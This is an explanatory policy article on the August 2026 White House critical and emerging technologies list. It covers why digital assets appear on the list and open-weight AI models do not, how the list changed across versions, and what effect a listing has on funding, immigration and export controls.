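# The August 2026 US critical technologies list: digital assets named, open-weight AI not

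## What the August 2026 list says and how it was reported

On 17 August 2026, the White House released its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), a 24-page document on how American science and technology should serve national security. Its Appendix A updates the official US list of critical and emerging technologies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) keeps the list, and federal agencies draw on it when they set research priorities and write security rules. The 2026 list has 14 technology areas, each with shorter entries called subfields.

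One subfield reads "Distributed ledger technologies and digital assets", which includes cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. No subfield mentions open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, a news article of 20 August, reported both facts together. The site gave search engines and social media a blunter title, "The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI". That title describes the list accurately, except that the White House did not use the word "crypto", but it is harder to say whether the White House made a mistake.

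### The terms in the headline

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is useful. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Google's Gemini, which handles text, images and sound, is an example.

Developers offer foundation models in two main ways. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or those of a few partners, and users send in requests and get answers back. With an open-weight model, such as Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, the developer publishes the weights as a file. A hospital or an army unit that downloads a Qwen model can run it on its own machines without an internet connection, train it further on its own records, and keep using it whatever Alibaba later decides. This is also the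 source of the risk, because nobody can call the file back. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July that Amazon, Google, Nvidia and many other companies signed, argues for open weights but concedes that after release the weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". A developer who releases only a model's weights may keep the training data and code private, and many do. Officials often treat the two together. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, for example, has a passage headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", so the administration was using the term a year before it drew up the 2026 list.

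A distributed ledger is a record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement with one another. Congress defines the term in the section of the US Code directly after the one that requires the strategy. The definition has three core parts: the ledger is shared across a network of devices or processes, each holding a full or partial copy; the copies stay synchronised; and new entries are added only under the ledger's consensus mechanism, its rule for reaching agreement. Bitcoin's blockchain, for example, works without a bank holding a master copy. Someone announces a payment to the network, computers gather recent payments into a block, the consensus mechanism settles which block comes next, and the network adds that block to every copy.

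A digital asset is a representation of value on such a ledger. Bitcoin and USDC are both examples. USDC is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, in this case one US dollar. The legal definition also covers private ledgers, which are open only to chosen participants. A group of manufacturers could use one to track aircraft parts without ever issuing a coin. The subfield is therefore wider than "crypto" in the everyday sense, and the headline is somewhat too narrow.

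### Why the White House wrote the strategy

The legal duty comes from section 10612 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2023). Within 90 days of sending Congress each National Security Strategy, the general statement of US security aims, the president, acting through the director of OSTP, must review the government's science and technology programmes, write or revise a strategy that supports the security strategy, and submit both the findings and the strategy to Congress.

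The White House posted the current National Security Strategy in December 2025. If it sent the document to Congress that month, the 90-day deadline passed by the end of March 2026, and the science strategy came at least four and a half months late. The requirement expires on 9 August 2027, five years after the Act became law.

Section 10612 calls for a "technology annex", which may be classified, in the report on the review, a separate document from the strategy. It does not call for a public list of critical technologies. OSTP already had its own list and chose this occasion to update it. The law therefore doesn't explain why any particular technology is on the list or off it. The section also calls for the strategy to include, as far as practicable, objectives, metrics and milestones for each relevant agency, but the published document has no such milestones.

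The White House released the strategy on 17 August 2026, though one report dates it a day later. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gives the 17th and quotes a post about the strategy that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, put on X that day. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, described the contents for the news site Nextgov at 22:20 UTC on the 17th, which was early evening in Washington. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, a short notice on the legal site Lawfare, gives 18 August. Willrich also notes that no White House had issued a document under this title since the Clinton administration in 1995. Later administrations put similar material into their national security strategies or into separate memos.

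The 2026 document repeatedly quotes the 2025 National Security Strategy, including a sentence that singles out AI, biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should lead the world. As Crypto News Australia's *Crypto Left Out of Trump's National Security Strategy* pointed out, the strategy mentions American leadership in "digital finance" but does not name cryptocurrency or blockchain. The 2026 list's digital assets subfield is therefore more explicit than anything on the subject in the strategy it supports.

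### How the document is built

The body of the strategy has four "pillars". The first is about focusing competition with rival states. In it, the White House picks three battlefield priorities: undersea warfare, space, and AI and autonomy. It also names twelve enabling technologies that agencies should favour. The second covers resilience, such as having spare capacity in critical systems and keeping hostile suppliers out of supply chains. The third covers speed, through less regulation and faster military purchasing. The fourth covers protection against theft and exploitation, through research security, investment screening and export controls (rules that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may go abroad).

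Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* sorted the document into four tiers and placed AI and autonomy in three of them: the top battlefield priorities, the enabling technologies, and the "potentially transformative" fields. In that last tier, the White House has in mind the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system that would match people across most kinds of mental work. Breaking Defense also noted that the White House wants "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only a "competitive advantage" in AI.

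The strategy mentions distributed ledgers and digital assets only in one line of its appendix. Its body does not discuss them or open-weight models, although it cites the AI Action Plan once, in connection with a proposed centre for sharing information about threats to AI security.

### What is on the list

Appendix A begins by defining critical and emerging technologies as advanced technologies that are, or may become, "critically important" to US national security. The White House adds that this is a narrower test than relevance, or even importance, to national security.

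The 14 areas hold 87 subfields between them, spread unevenly.

| Area | Number of subfields | One of the subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing and materials | 7 | High entropy alloys |
| Artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy | 12 | Foundation models |
| Biotechnology | 6 | Neurotechnologies |
| Communications and networking | 7 | Spectrum access technologies |
| Directed energy | 3 | Lasers |
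| Future computing technologies | 8 | Brain-computer interfaces |
| Hypersonics and advanced missile technologies | 5 | Propulsion |
| Information management and cybersecurity | 8 | Distributed ledger technologies and digital assets |
| Nuclear energy | 4 | Fusion energy |
| Positioning, navigation, and timing | 4 | Detection of jamming and spoofing |
| Quantum information technologies | 4 | Quantum sensing |
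| Semiconductors and microelectronics | 8 | Integrated photonics |
| Sensing and signature management | 4 | Adaptive optics |
| Space technologies | 7 | Reusable space launch |

AI has more subfields than any other area. All twelve are below, each with a plain gloss after the White House's wording:

- **Perception, recognition, and sensor fusion:** identifying objects and combining the readings of several sensors.
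- **Planning, reasoning, and decision-making:** working out a course of action.
- **Robotics and embodied intelligence:** AI in machines that move and handle things.
- **Foundation models, including large language, multimodal, and world systems:** general-purpose models, among them "world" models that predict how a physical scene will change.
- **Multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence:** many programs or drones working together.
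- **Autonomous systems for surface, air, maritime, space, and cyber domains:** vehicles and software that operate with little or no human steering.
- **Autonomous command and control:** software that directs forces.
- **Autonomous agent identification and authentication:** establishing which AI agent is acting, and on whose authority.
- **Interpretability and control:** understanding what happens inside a model and keeping its behaviour within limits.
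- **Adversarial robustness and AI security:** resistance to deceptive inputs, tampering and theft.
- **Techniques to enable next-generation AI systems, such as continual learning:** for example, methods that let a model go on learning after its initial training.
- **Distributed and privacy-preserving machine learning:** training on data that stays with its separate owners.

The entry for foundation models does not distinguish between open and closed ones. As worded, it covers any large language model, including open-weight models such as Qwen and closed ones such as Claude. The White House did not list open release as something to promote or guard against. The other eleven entries name capabilities, techniques and kinds of system, and none concerns how a developer distributes the result.

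Digital assets are listed elsewhere, as the third of eight subfields under information management and cybersecurity. The other subfields include data storage, digital identity and biometrics, the security of computing supply chains, and post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers). The 2026 list has no area for finance, and the words "cryptocurrency" and "blockchain" do not appear anywhere in the document. Digital assets were also on the previous list, in 2024, along with distributed ledgers, according to Ledger Insights, a trade publication on ledger technology.

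Two sentences in the strategy limit the significance of any single entry or omission. In the introduction to the appendix, the White House writes that the subfields under each area "illustrate its scope but are not meant to be comprehensive". It then instructs agencies to keep a dedicated focus on American leadership in each identified area, without giving the subfields separate standing.

The second comes at the end of the strategy's main text. OSTP and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security and foreign policy, are to coordinate technology-specific "strategies or plans at the next level of detail" for the technologies in Appendix A. The plans should account for competitors' likely moves and responses. The White House set no deadline for them, as MeriTalk noted. It also did not promise to publish them, or say whether each of the 14 areas would get its own.

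### How the omission became the story

The first reports focused on other topics. On the day of the release, Graham highlighted research security and the plan to attract foreign talent, which he contrasted with the National Security Strategy's harsher language about global talent and American workers. MeriTalk correctly counted 14 areas and summarized the main cyber priorities, but did not mention digital assets.

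Patrick Tucker raised the issue of open weights on 19 August in *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military, deterring China* (Tucker, 2026), published by the defence news site Defense One and also by its sister site Nextgov. The summary under the headline mentions the strategy's provisions that encourage innovation and then "a glaring omission"; the site filed the article under "open weight". Tucker argues that the White House favoured a few large companies and their costly approach to AI over cheaper alternatives.

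The Next Web followed a day later, credited Tucker with spotting the gap, and added the comparison with crypto. It also named brain-computer interfaces as a second surprising inclusion. Most of its factual claims match the full text of the strategy. It reported that the word "open" appears five times and never describes a model. The count is right if it includes "openness". Three of the uses concern research and two concern investment. The article is also right that the strategy never mentions model weights or open-source software.

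The article opens with a count of 15 critical technology areas, but there are 14. It does not explain its figure, which could come from adding the three battlefield priorities to the twelve enabling technologies, though that would count AI twice and leave out biotechnology and quantum information.

Tucker had drawn on an essay of 18 August by Michael Schiffer, a general argument about technology policy. The Next Web also wrote, incorrectly, that the essay was published a day before the strategy was reported. Graham's report, the first coverage, had appeared on 17 August, a day before the essay.

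The article's more important point stands: by its account, Schiffer never mentions the strategy, and it was Tucker who applied his argument to it.

The Next Web also said OpenAI and Anthropic were absent when the large AI companies took sides on open weights in July. If it meant the industry letter of 24 July, the copy on Microsoft's website confirms only Anthropic's absence, because it lists OpenAI as a signatory. OpenAI may have signed late.

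The article rightly quoted the White House's caveat about the subfields and said that open weights might still appear in a later plan. It slightly overstated the text when it referred to an AI plan that OSTP "still owes". The White House committed to coordinating "strategies or plans" for the listed technologies. The natural reading is that this includes a plan for AI, but the sentence does not specifically mention one.

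Other outlets emphasized different parts of the 24-page document. Gertz's *White House Tech Strategy Lists Navy Submarines As Top Priority* (2026), in the Washington Times, led with submarines. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* led with what had been dropped from the list since 2024. In China, 环球杂志's *白宫不装了，一张“作战地图”曝光* (2026) called the strategy a "battle map" and considered the 14 areas less notable than the new logic for choosing them, which puts national security first. Breaking Defense, whose readers have a professional interest in military technology, mentioned neither crypto nor open-weight models.

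## Earlier versions of the list and what it is used for

The White House has published four versions of the list since October 2020, two under President Trump and two under President Biden. Distributed ledgers are on all four and digital assets on the last three, so neither was new in August 2026. No version has named open-source or open-weight AI.

| List | Areas | Wording on ledgers and digital assets | Wording on AI |
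|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 20 | "Distributed Ledger Technologies", a whole area | "Artificial Intelligence", a whole area without subfields |
| February 2022 | 19 | "Distributed ledger technologies" and "Digital assets", two subfields of "Financial Technologies" | "Artificial Intelligence (AI)", with 7 subfields, none of them about language models |
| February 2024 | 18 | The same two subfields, now under "Data Privacy, Data Security, and Cybersecurity Technologies" | "Artificial Intelligence (AI)", with 10 subfields, among them "Foundation models" and "Generative AI systems, multimodal and large language models" |
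| August 2026 | 14 | "Distributed ledger technologies and digital assets", one subfield of "Information management and cybersecurity" | "Artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy", with 12 subfields, among them "Foundation models, including large language, multimodal, and world systems" |

### How the wording moved

The series began in the first Trump administration, with an annex to the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). The annex listed 20 technology areas in alphabetical order, drawn from the mission priorities that departments and agencies had reported to National Security Council staff. Distributed ledgers had their own area, as did AI, semiconductors, agriculture and public health. CoinDesk (2020), a cryptocurrency news site, reported the ledgers' inclusion on the day of the release, almost six years before The Next Web's headline, and noted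 that the document had no hard numbers or concrete roadmap.

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, first listed digital assets in its *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022). Experts from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices worked on the update for a year. They divided the areas into subfields for the first time, except for "Networked Sensors and Sensing", perhaps because it nearly duplicated another area. They also moved distributed ledgers into a new area for financial technologies, alongside digital assets, digital payments and digital identity.

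Two years later, the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) abolished the finance area and moved its four entries to an area on data and cybersecurity, where Ledger Insights described digital assets and ledgers as "buried". In 2026, the White House merged ledgers and digital assets into a single entry and dropped digital payments. In six years the subject has shrunk from a whole area to one shared entry, so the wording of the 2026 list, at least, demotes crypto rather than promoting it.

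The AI section, by contrast, became more detailed between 2020 and 2022. The 2020 list had only a single AI entry, "Artificial Intelligence". The 2022 list had three entries for methods ("Machine learning", "Deep learning" and "Reinforcement learning"), two for abilities ("Sensory perception and recognition" and "Planning, reasoning, and decision making") and two vaguer ones ("Next-generation AI" and "Safe and/or secure AI").

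In February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, the council added the entries on foundation models and generative AI, along with "AI assurance and assessment techniques" and "Synthetic data approaches for training, tuning, and testing". It changed the entry on safe AI to "Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use" and removed "Next-generation AI".

Under a drafting rule in the 2022 document, subfields were to focus, where possible, on core technologies and not on applications or performance. This may help explain why open-weight models have never had an entry, because open release is a developer's choice about an existing model and is hard to describe as a core technology.

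Still, officials have applied the rule loosely. The 2024 list included "Advanced cloud services", which is largely a way of delivering computing to customers, and the 2026 list includes "Hardened operating systems for consumer use", which specifies a market. The White House could have added an entry for open-weight models without breaking with the earlier lists.

### From 18 areas to 14

The 2026 list has 14 areas, down from 18, and 87 subfields, down from about 120. Some of the reduction is only rearrangement. For example, the AI area now includes robotics and uncrewed vehicles, which had their own area in 2024, and advanced materials was combined with manufacturing.

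Other technologies did disappear, and Tom's Hardware listed the main ones. Gas turbine engines have no successor on the list. The area for human-machine interfaces is gone, along with augmented and virtual reality, although "Advanced spatial computing" might still cover some of the same headsets. The White House replaced clean energy with an area for nuclear energy alone, which removed batteries, renewable generation and the technologies that connect power sources to the grid. Cloud services and the 2024 entry "High-performance data storage and data centers" are also gone. Data storage now falls under information management, but data centres are not listed.

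The additions include high entropy alloys, which mix several metals in similar proportions; integrated photonics, which puts optical components on a chip; and hardened operating systems, which are built to resist attack. Post-quantum cryptography and brain-computer interfaces were on the 2022 list, dropped out in 2024 and have now returned. The 2022 list put post-quantum cryptography under quantum technologies. The Next Web picked out brain-computer interfaces as another surprise.

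The 2026 list also dropped the separate entries for machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Foundation models, which are a product of machine learning, have their own entry, so the removal does not show that the White House has lost interest in machine learning. A technology's absence from the subfields is therefore weak evidence of low priority when a broader entry covers it.

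The list's status also changed. In 2022 and 2024 the council defined critical and emerging technologies as "potentially significant" to national security and warned readers not to treat the list as "a priority list for either policy development or funding". It said agencies "may consult" the list. The 2026 version narrows the test to critical importance, drops the warning, and sets out what agencies "should" do about the listed areas.

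The earlier documents listed "key subfields" to set out each area's scope in more detail. The White House now presents the subfields only as examples, so a missing subfield means less than it would have in 2024.

New versions have come out at irregular intervals. The 2020 strategy said the list would be reviewed every year, and the next version came out 16 months later. The 2024 document said the list would be updated at least every two years, and the next version took two and a half. If that pattern holds, a technology left out in 2026 might not be considered again until 2028 or later, unless OSTP covers it in one of the more detailed plans.

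### What a place on the list does

In the strategy, the White House tells agencies to keep a research focus on the listed areas and develop faster ways of funding research in them. When a technology is at an early or middle stage of development, agencies should pursue partnerships with private companies and give the listed areas priority. At later stages, they should mostly leave development to the private sector and act as a customer.

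The White House wants more scholarships and fellowships in "designated" critical technologies, and for schools to introduce pupils to the basic concepts. It is also expanding cooperation with allies on several of the listed areas through bilateral technology agreements.

In *OSTP Issues National Security Science, Tech Strategy*, Smith (2026) expects each listed area to also get one of the more detailed plans, though the White House did not promise that.

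The list provides no funding. Congress decides what agencies can spend, and a separate White House memorandum sets the research budget priorities for fiscal year 2028. A scientist whose field is on the list may find more competitions to enter, but is not entitled to a grant.

The list imposes no export controls either. The strategy's passage on export controls does not refer to the appendix or direct the Commerce Department to control the technologies in it. News reports have been less careful. Tom's Hardware wrote that agencies use the list when they write export rules, screen foreign investment and vet research proposals. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), which runs a science policy news service, likewise described the list as "used in export controls" in *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026).

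Officials who write rules do read the list. The 2024 version invited agencies to consult it when working out how to protect sensitive technology, and the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Biden Administration Updates List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2022), expected the 2022 version to help guide export controls and investment screening. The list can influence those controls, but they are set out in separate rules with their own procedures, so a company does not need an export licence just because its product matches a line in Appendix A.

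### Who else relies on it

The list probably affects individuals most through immigration. A foreign scientist applying for a green card on the basis of an advanced degree normally needs a job offer and a certification based on the US labour market. A national interest waiver removes both requirements, so the scientist can apply without an employer. According to the National Law Review, applicants must show that their proposed work has substantial merit and national importance, that they are well placed to advance it, and that the country would benefit from the waiver.

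The rule is in the US Citizenship and Immigration Services policy manual, at volume 6, part F, chapter 5, section D.2. According to the Institute for Progress' *Updates to the National Interest Waiver process*, an advanced degree related to a critical and emerging technology carries particular weight on all three tests. Officers consult a list to decide which technologies count as critical and emerging. Clark Hill's *USCIS Policy Manual Update and Recent Trends in EB-2 National Interest Waiver* also describes the manual as stressing these fields. A match with the list is useful evidence, but the applicant still has to pass all three tests.

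President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included measures to simplify the visa process for experts in critical and emerging technologies, and it used the list to define those technologies, AIP reported when the 2024 version came out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AIP also noted that the Biden White House had chosen some of the listed technologies as a focus for American work in international standards bodies.

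Universities use the list in research security, which aims to keep foreign governments from exploiting academic work. *Critical & Emerging Technologies*, a guidance page from Stony Brook University's research security office, already reproduces the 14 areas of the 2026 list and refers researchers to Appendix A for the subfields. Lehigh University's research office has posted the White House appendix as a separate file. The 2024 version also circulated widely on campuses, for example in the University of Missouri System's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List* and on the University of Maryland's *2024 Critical and Emerging Technologies List* page.

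Researchers at Stony Brook must determine for themselves whether their project involves a listed technology. If it does, and it also involves a foreign partner, foreign funding, unpublished data or something similar, they should contact the office, which considers the technology as one factor among several. Research on a listed technology is not automatically restricted, classified or export controlled, and according to the guidance, many projects in these areas may remain unrestricted and open to publication.

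This is the university's own rule. The main federal directive behind such offices is National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, from the first Trump administration. In the strategy, the White House describes the memorandum as mostly about making researchers aware of threats and having them disclose conflicts of interest and commitment. Funding agencies can add requirements and may define sensitive technologies differently, so Stony Brook tells researchers to check the terms of each grant.

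### Three lists with similar names

The list's name invites confusion with three others, two of which have more legal force.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of, and investments in, American businesses for national security risks. Its rules define "critical technologies" in section 800.215 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The definition, given in eCFR's *Critical technologies*, consists of other legal lists and does not include the OSTP list. It covers military goods on the US Munitions List, certain items on the Commerce Department's export control list, nuclear equipment and facilities, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and emerging technologies controlled under export law.

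The difference matters because CFIUS review is largely voluntary, but an investor may have to file if the American business makes or develops a critical technology that would require a licence to export to that investor. Mondaq's *The Bright Line Gets Brighter* explains this requirement well but wrongly presents the 2022 OSTP update as a revision of the technologies that trigger it.

OSTP can, however, influence CFIUS reviews indirectly. President Biden's *Executive Order 14083* (2022) told OSTP to periodically publish a list of technology sectors that are fundamental to American technological leadership, which CFIUS was to consider "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS* report noted that this might broaden the range of technologies the committee considers. The order does not specify the critical and emerging technologies list, though OSTP could plausibly use it for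 this purpose. The order also names AI directly, so the committee would not need an OSTP list to examine a foreign investor's stake in an AI developer.

Export-control law has a separate process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies". Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the president to run it regularly with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies (U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*). The Commerce Department has since given up on sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" and calls them all "Section 1758 technologies", according to the law firm Linklaters in *Emerging and Foundational Technologies Update*. Once Commerce controls a technology under this section, it also counts as a critical technology for CFIUS. OSTP can add an entry to its own list without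 starting either process.

The Pentagon's "critical technology areas" set out the military's own priorities. The department cut them from 14 to six in November 2025, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List*. The OSTP list now has 14 areas, the same number the Pentagon's had before the cut, so the two are easy to confuse.

*War Department narrows technology development focus to half dozen areas* (Lopez, 2025) lists the six priorities that remained after the department cut its list from 14: applied AI, biomanufacturing, logistics under attack, quantum technology and battlefield information, directed energy at scale, and hypersonic weapons at scale. Neither digital assets nor open-weight models are among them. Emil Michael, the official in charge, said in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop that having 14 priorities "means no priorities at all". The White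 House list issued nine months later has 14 entries.

### What the list changes in three cases

Suppose a university lab is training a language model with federal money and plans to publish the weights. The project falls under "Foundation models" on the 2026 list, as it would have in 2024. A research agency can count the project towards its focus on AI, and the lab's graduate students may benefit if agencies create more fellowships. A foreign researcher on the team could cite the entry when applying for a national interest waiver.

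The burden is mostly administrative. If the lab takes on a partner in another country, a research security office like Stony Brook's may ask more questions than it would about a project in a field outside the list, such as medieval history. Export law and the terms of the grant determine whether the lab can share its code or weights with that partner.

The plan to publish the weights does not affect any of this. An entry for open-weight models would leave the project in the same area, with the same access to partnerships and fellowships, but it would give the lab a better argument for funding. An agency official unsure whether to fund a model that anyone could download could cite a White House document that favoured the idea, or at least treated it as important. That could matter in a close decision, though it would not guarantee the grant or protect the lab from a later rule restricting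 release.

A start-up building a ledger on which banks can settle payments, for example, could have pointed to three relevant entries in 2024 (ledgers, digital assets and digital payments), but now has only one. If the firm is still working on a hard technical problem, such as keeping the ledger secure against quantum computers, the entry might help it win a research partnership with an agency. Once the product is close to market, government should, under the strategy, rely on private development and perhaps buy the result.

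The entry does not exempt the firm from financial regulation or make its token a government-approved asset. If a foreign investor wanted a stake, the firm's lawyers would check its software against the Commerce Department's export control list, which includes some encryption products, to see whether a CFIUS filing is mandatory. They would have to do this even if Appendix A had never included digital assets.

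The list no longer includes data centres, and the White House did not explain the removal. AIP linked it to the large private build-out already under way, which fits the strategy's instruction that agencies spend where they can complement private investment instead of competing with it. The removal changes very little in practice for a company building data centres. Its planning permission and grid connection never depended on the list, and its customers still want the computing power.

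The administration still supports the builder too. The 2025 AI Action Plan devotes one of its three main parts to building AI infrastructure, and the August 2026 strategy calls for more apprenticeships and new qualifications in that field. "High-performance supercomputing, including for AI applications" is still on the list, under future computing technologies. The clearest loser might be a foreign engineer who designs cooling systems for data centres and wants a national interest waiver. If immigration officers work from the new list, that engineer can no longer cite an entry that names data centres and will have to argue that the work belongs under supercomputing.

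## The case for and against listing digital assets

The White House gives no reason for listing digital assets, so any case for listing them has to come from other documents. Most of those are about money and markets, and only one comes close to making a security argument.

### What other official documents offer

President Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025, "Strengthening American Leadership in Digital Financial Technology", set the administration's policy on digital assets. It defines a digital asset as "any digital representation of value that is recorded on a distributed ledger" and gives cryptocurrencies, digital tokens and stablecoins as examples (Federal Register, 2025). The order supports people's freedom to use public blockchains, write software for them and hold their own coins. It also promotes dollar-backed stablecoins worldwide and forbids agencies from creating a central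 bank digital currency, a digital dollar that the Federal Reserve would owe to the holder.

Its reasons are mainly economic: innovation, growth and international leadership. It treats national security mostly as a matter of procedure, in a sentence directing a new working group to consult the National Security Council on such matters. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the White House digital assets report*, which summarises the group's July 2025 report, also describes a programme for innovation and clearer regulation.

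The working group's membership is more suggestive. It included the president's assistant for science and technology, Michael Kratsios, who also directs OSTP. The office that keeps the critical technologies list was therefore represented in the administration's main forum on crypto. The order's definition of a blockchain also includes publicly available source code, so the administration was willing to define at least one technology partly by its openness.

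In March 2025, Trump ordered a strategic bitcoin reserve, made up of coins the government had already seized from criminals, and told agencies not to sell them. The government then held an estimated 200,000 bitcoin. In July 2025 he signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins. It requires issuers to back every token with cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets, and to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 includes a brief commitment to support the security of cryptocurrencies and blockchain technologies. This is the nearest thing to an official security rationale for the 2026 entry.

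### Three meanings of "critical"

People who call crypto critical to national security can mean that ledgers are useful security tools, that dollar stablecoins extend American financial power, or that the government has to understand digital assets because hostile states use them. These claims need different evidence, and someone could accept one and reject the other two.

**Ledgers as security tools.** Each block in a blockchain contains a hash of the block before it, a short code computed from that block's contents. If someone alters an old record, the hash of its block changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next block, so anyone with a copy can detect the change. This would be useful for tracking parts through a supply chain. The White House wants research on "digital tools for verifying component provenance", but it does not say the tools should be ledgers.

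In the best-known trial of a supply-chain blockchain, Walmart and IBM cut the time needed to trace a packet of sliced mangoes back to the farm from almost seven days to 2.2 seconds. But much of that gain probably came from replacing scattered paperwork with shared digital records, which an ordinary database can also hold. TradeLens, IBM's larger venture with the shipping company Maersk, closed because too few companies in the industry joined. A blockchain also cannot verify that the first entry is true, so if a supplier registers a counterfeit chip as genuine, the blockchain will preserve the false record.

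Some of the benefit claimed for digital assets is available without cryptocurrency. Web browsers already use public, tamper-evident logs, with no coins or miners, to expose wrongly issued website certificates. The benefit supports some research on ledgers, but it gives little reason to list digital assets.

**Stablecoins and the dollar.** When someone in Argentina buys a dollar stablecoin, the issuer typically puts the money into American government debt. This gives the buyer a dollar they can use on a phone and the Treasury another lender. Nearly all stablecoins by value track the dollar. Tether, the largest issuer, reported about $135 billion in exposure to Treasury debt at the end of September 2025, more than many national governments hold.

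That was still less than half a percent of the Treasury's marketable debt. Tether is also based in El Salvador, so the US has less direct power over it than over an American bank. The benefits to the dollar are real and could grow a lot, but they depend mostly on reserve rules, bank supervision and foreign demand, which research agencies have little to do with.

The claim that adversaries use digital assets has the most direct connection to national security. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency for governments and businesses, estimated that North Korean hackers stole at least $2 billion in all of 2025. North Korea has few other ways to earn foreign currency, and US officials say the proceeds help pay for its weapons programmes.

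Sanctions evasion involves larger sums. According to Chainalysis, illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, and the share going to sanctioned entities rose sharply. Stablecoins made up 84% of the illicit total, so the tokens that extend the dollar's reach also help people evade dollar sanctions. Chainalysis sells tracing services, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. It put illicit activity at under 1% of the transaction volume it could attribute.

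Public ledgers also help investigators, because every payment stays visible. After Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoin in 2021, federal agents traced the coins from address to address and recovered almost 64 of them. Agencies need people who can trace payments, and they need research to keep up with new ways of hiding them. Listing a technology for this reason does not mean endorsing it, just as listing biological threat detection does not mean endorsing biological weapons.

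### Two objections about what belongs on the list

One objection is that crypto is a mature industry that can pay for its own research. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call*, put the market value of all cryptocurrencies at just under $2 trillion even after a sharp fall. The White House wants agencies to complement private investment, and an exchange or a stablecoin issuer has little need for a federal grant to build its next product.

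The reply is that companies have weak incentives to study problems in a network that none of them owns. In 2022, for example, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits, working for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, found that three internet providers carried about 60% of Bitcoin traffic. This concentration matters to anyone who assumes that the network has no central points of failure, but no company is in the business of reducing it. Tracing methods and the security of shared software raise similar problems. The objection is therefore much stronger against subsidies for commercial products than against public research on security.

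Commercial success does not disqualify a technology from being critical. If it did, reusable rockets would not be on the list, since private companies have been flying them for years.

The second objection is that digital assets are a class of financial claims, and the list is supposed to name technologies. Defenders can answer that a bitcoin exists only as an entry on its ledger, so the asset's security is hard to separate from the technology's. That is fair for Bitcoin, but less so for a stablecoin, whose value depends on the issuer keeping its promise and holding enough Treasury bills.

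The objection is mostly right about the drafting. "Distributed ledger technologies" would have covered the technical work, as it did in 2020. The extra words make clear that the subfield includes research on wallets, tokens and theft, but "digital asset security" would have done this more precisely.

### The president's family businesses

The entry also raises a conflict-of-interest question, because the president's family makes money from crypto. The family is a partner in World Liberty Financial, a crypto company that issues the dollar stablecoin USD1. Three days before his 2025 inauguration, Donald Trump launched a memecoin, a token with no purpose beyond trading and novelty. His sons Eric and Donald Jr. have backed American Bitcoin, a bitcoin mining company.

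Reuters calculated in October 2025 that the family business had taken in about $800 million from crypto ventures in the first half of that year, mostly from selling tokens. It also reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment company, would use the stablecoin USD1 to pay for a $2 billion stake in the exchange Binance. A stablecoin issuer usually keeps the interest on its reserves, which at 4% would be $80 million a year on $2 billion. The family could therefore earn a lot from policies that make stablecoins more popular.

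The White House denies a conflict of interest. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt has said that neither the president nor his family has ever engaged in conflicts of interest or ever will, and officials say his children manage his assets in a trust. Critics find the trust inadequate because it does not stop him from knowing what his family owns or benefiting from it later.

No public evidence connects these businesses to the line in Appendix A, and the timing counts against the idea that they got digital assets listed. The Biden administration added digital assets in 2022, before World Liberty existed, and the 2026 list gives the subject less space. The family's interests may have made officials reluctant to remove the entry when they were cutting so many others, but nobody has shown this. The conflict of interest is a much better reason to scrutinize stablecoin rules, which directly affect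 the family's income, than the listing of a subfield, which provides no money.

### The December 2026 warning

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agency did not say which systems or how the attacks work.

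*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a report for the cybersecurity news site The Record, covers both the warning and a calmer joint statement, in which the NSA and two other federal bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That evening, eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the call to upgrade.

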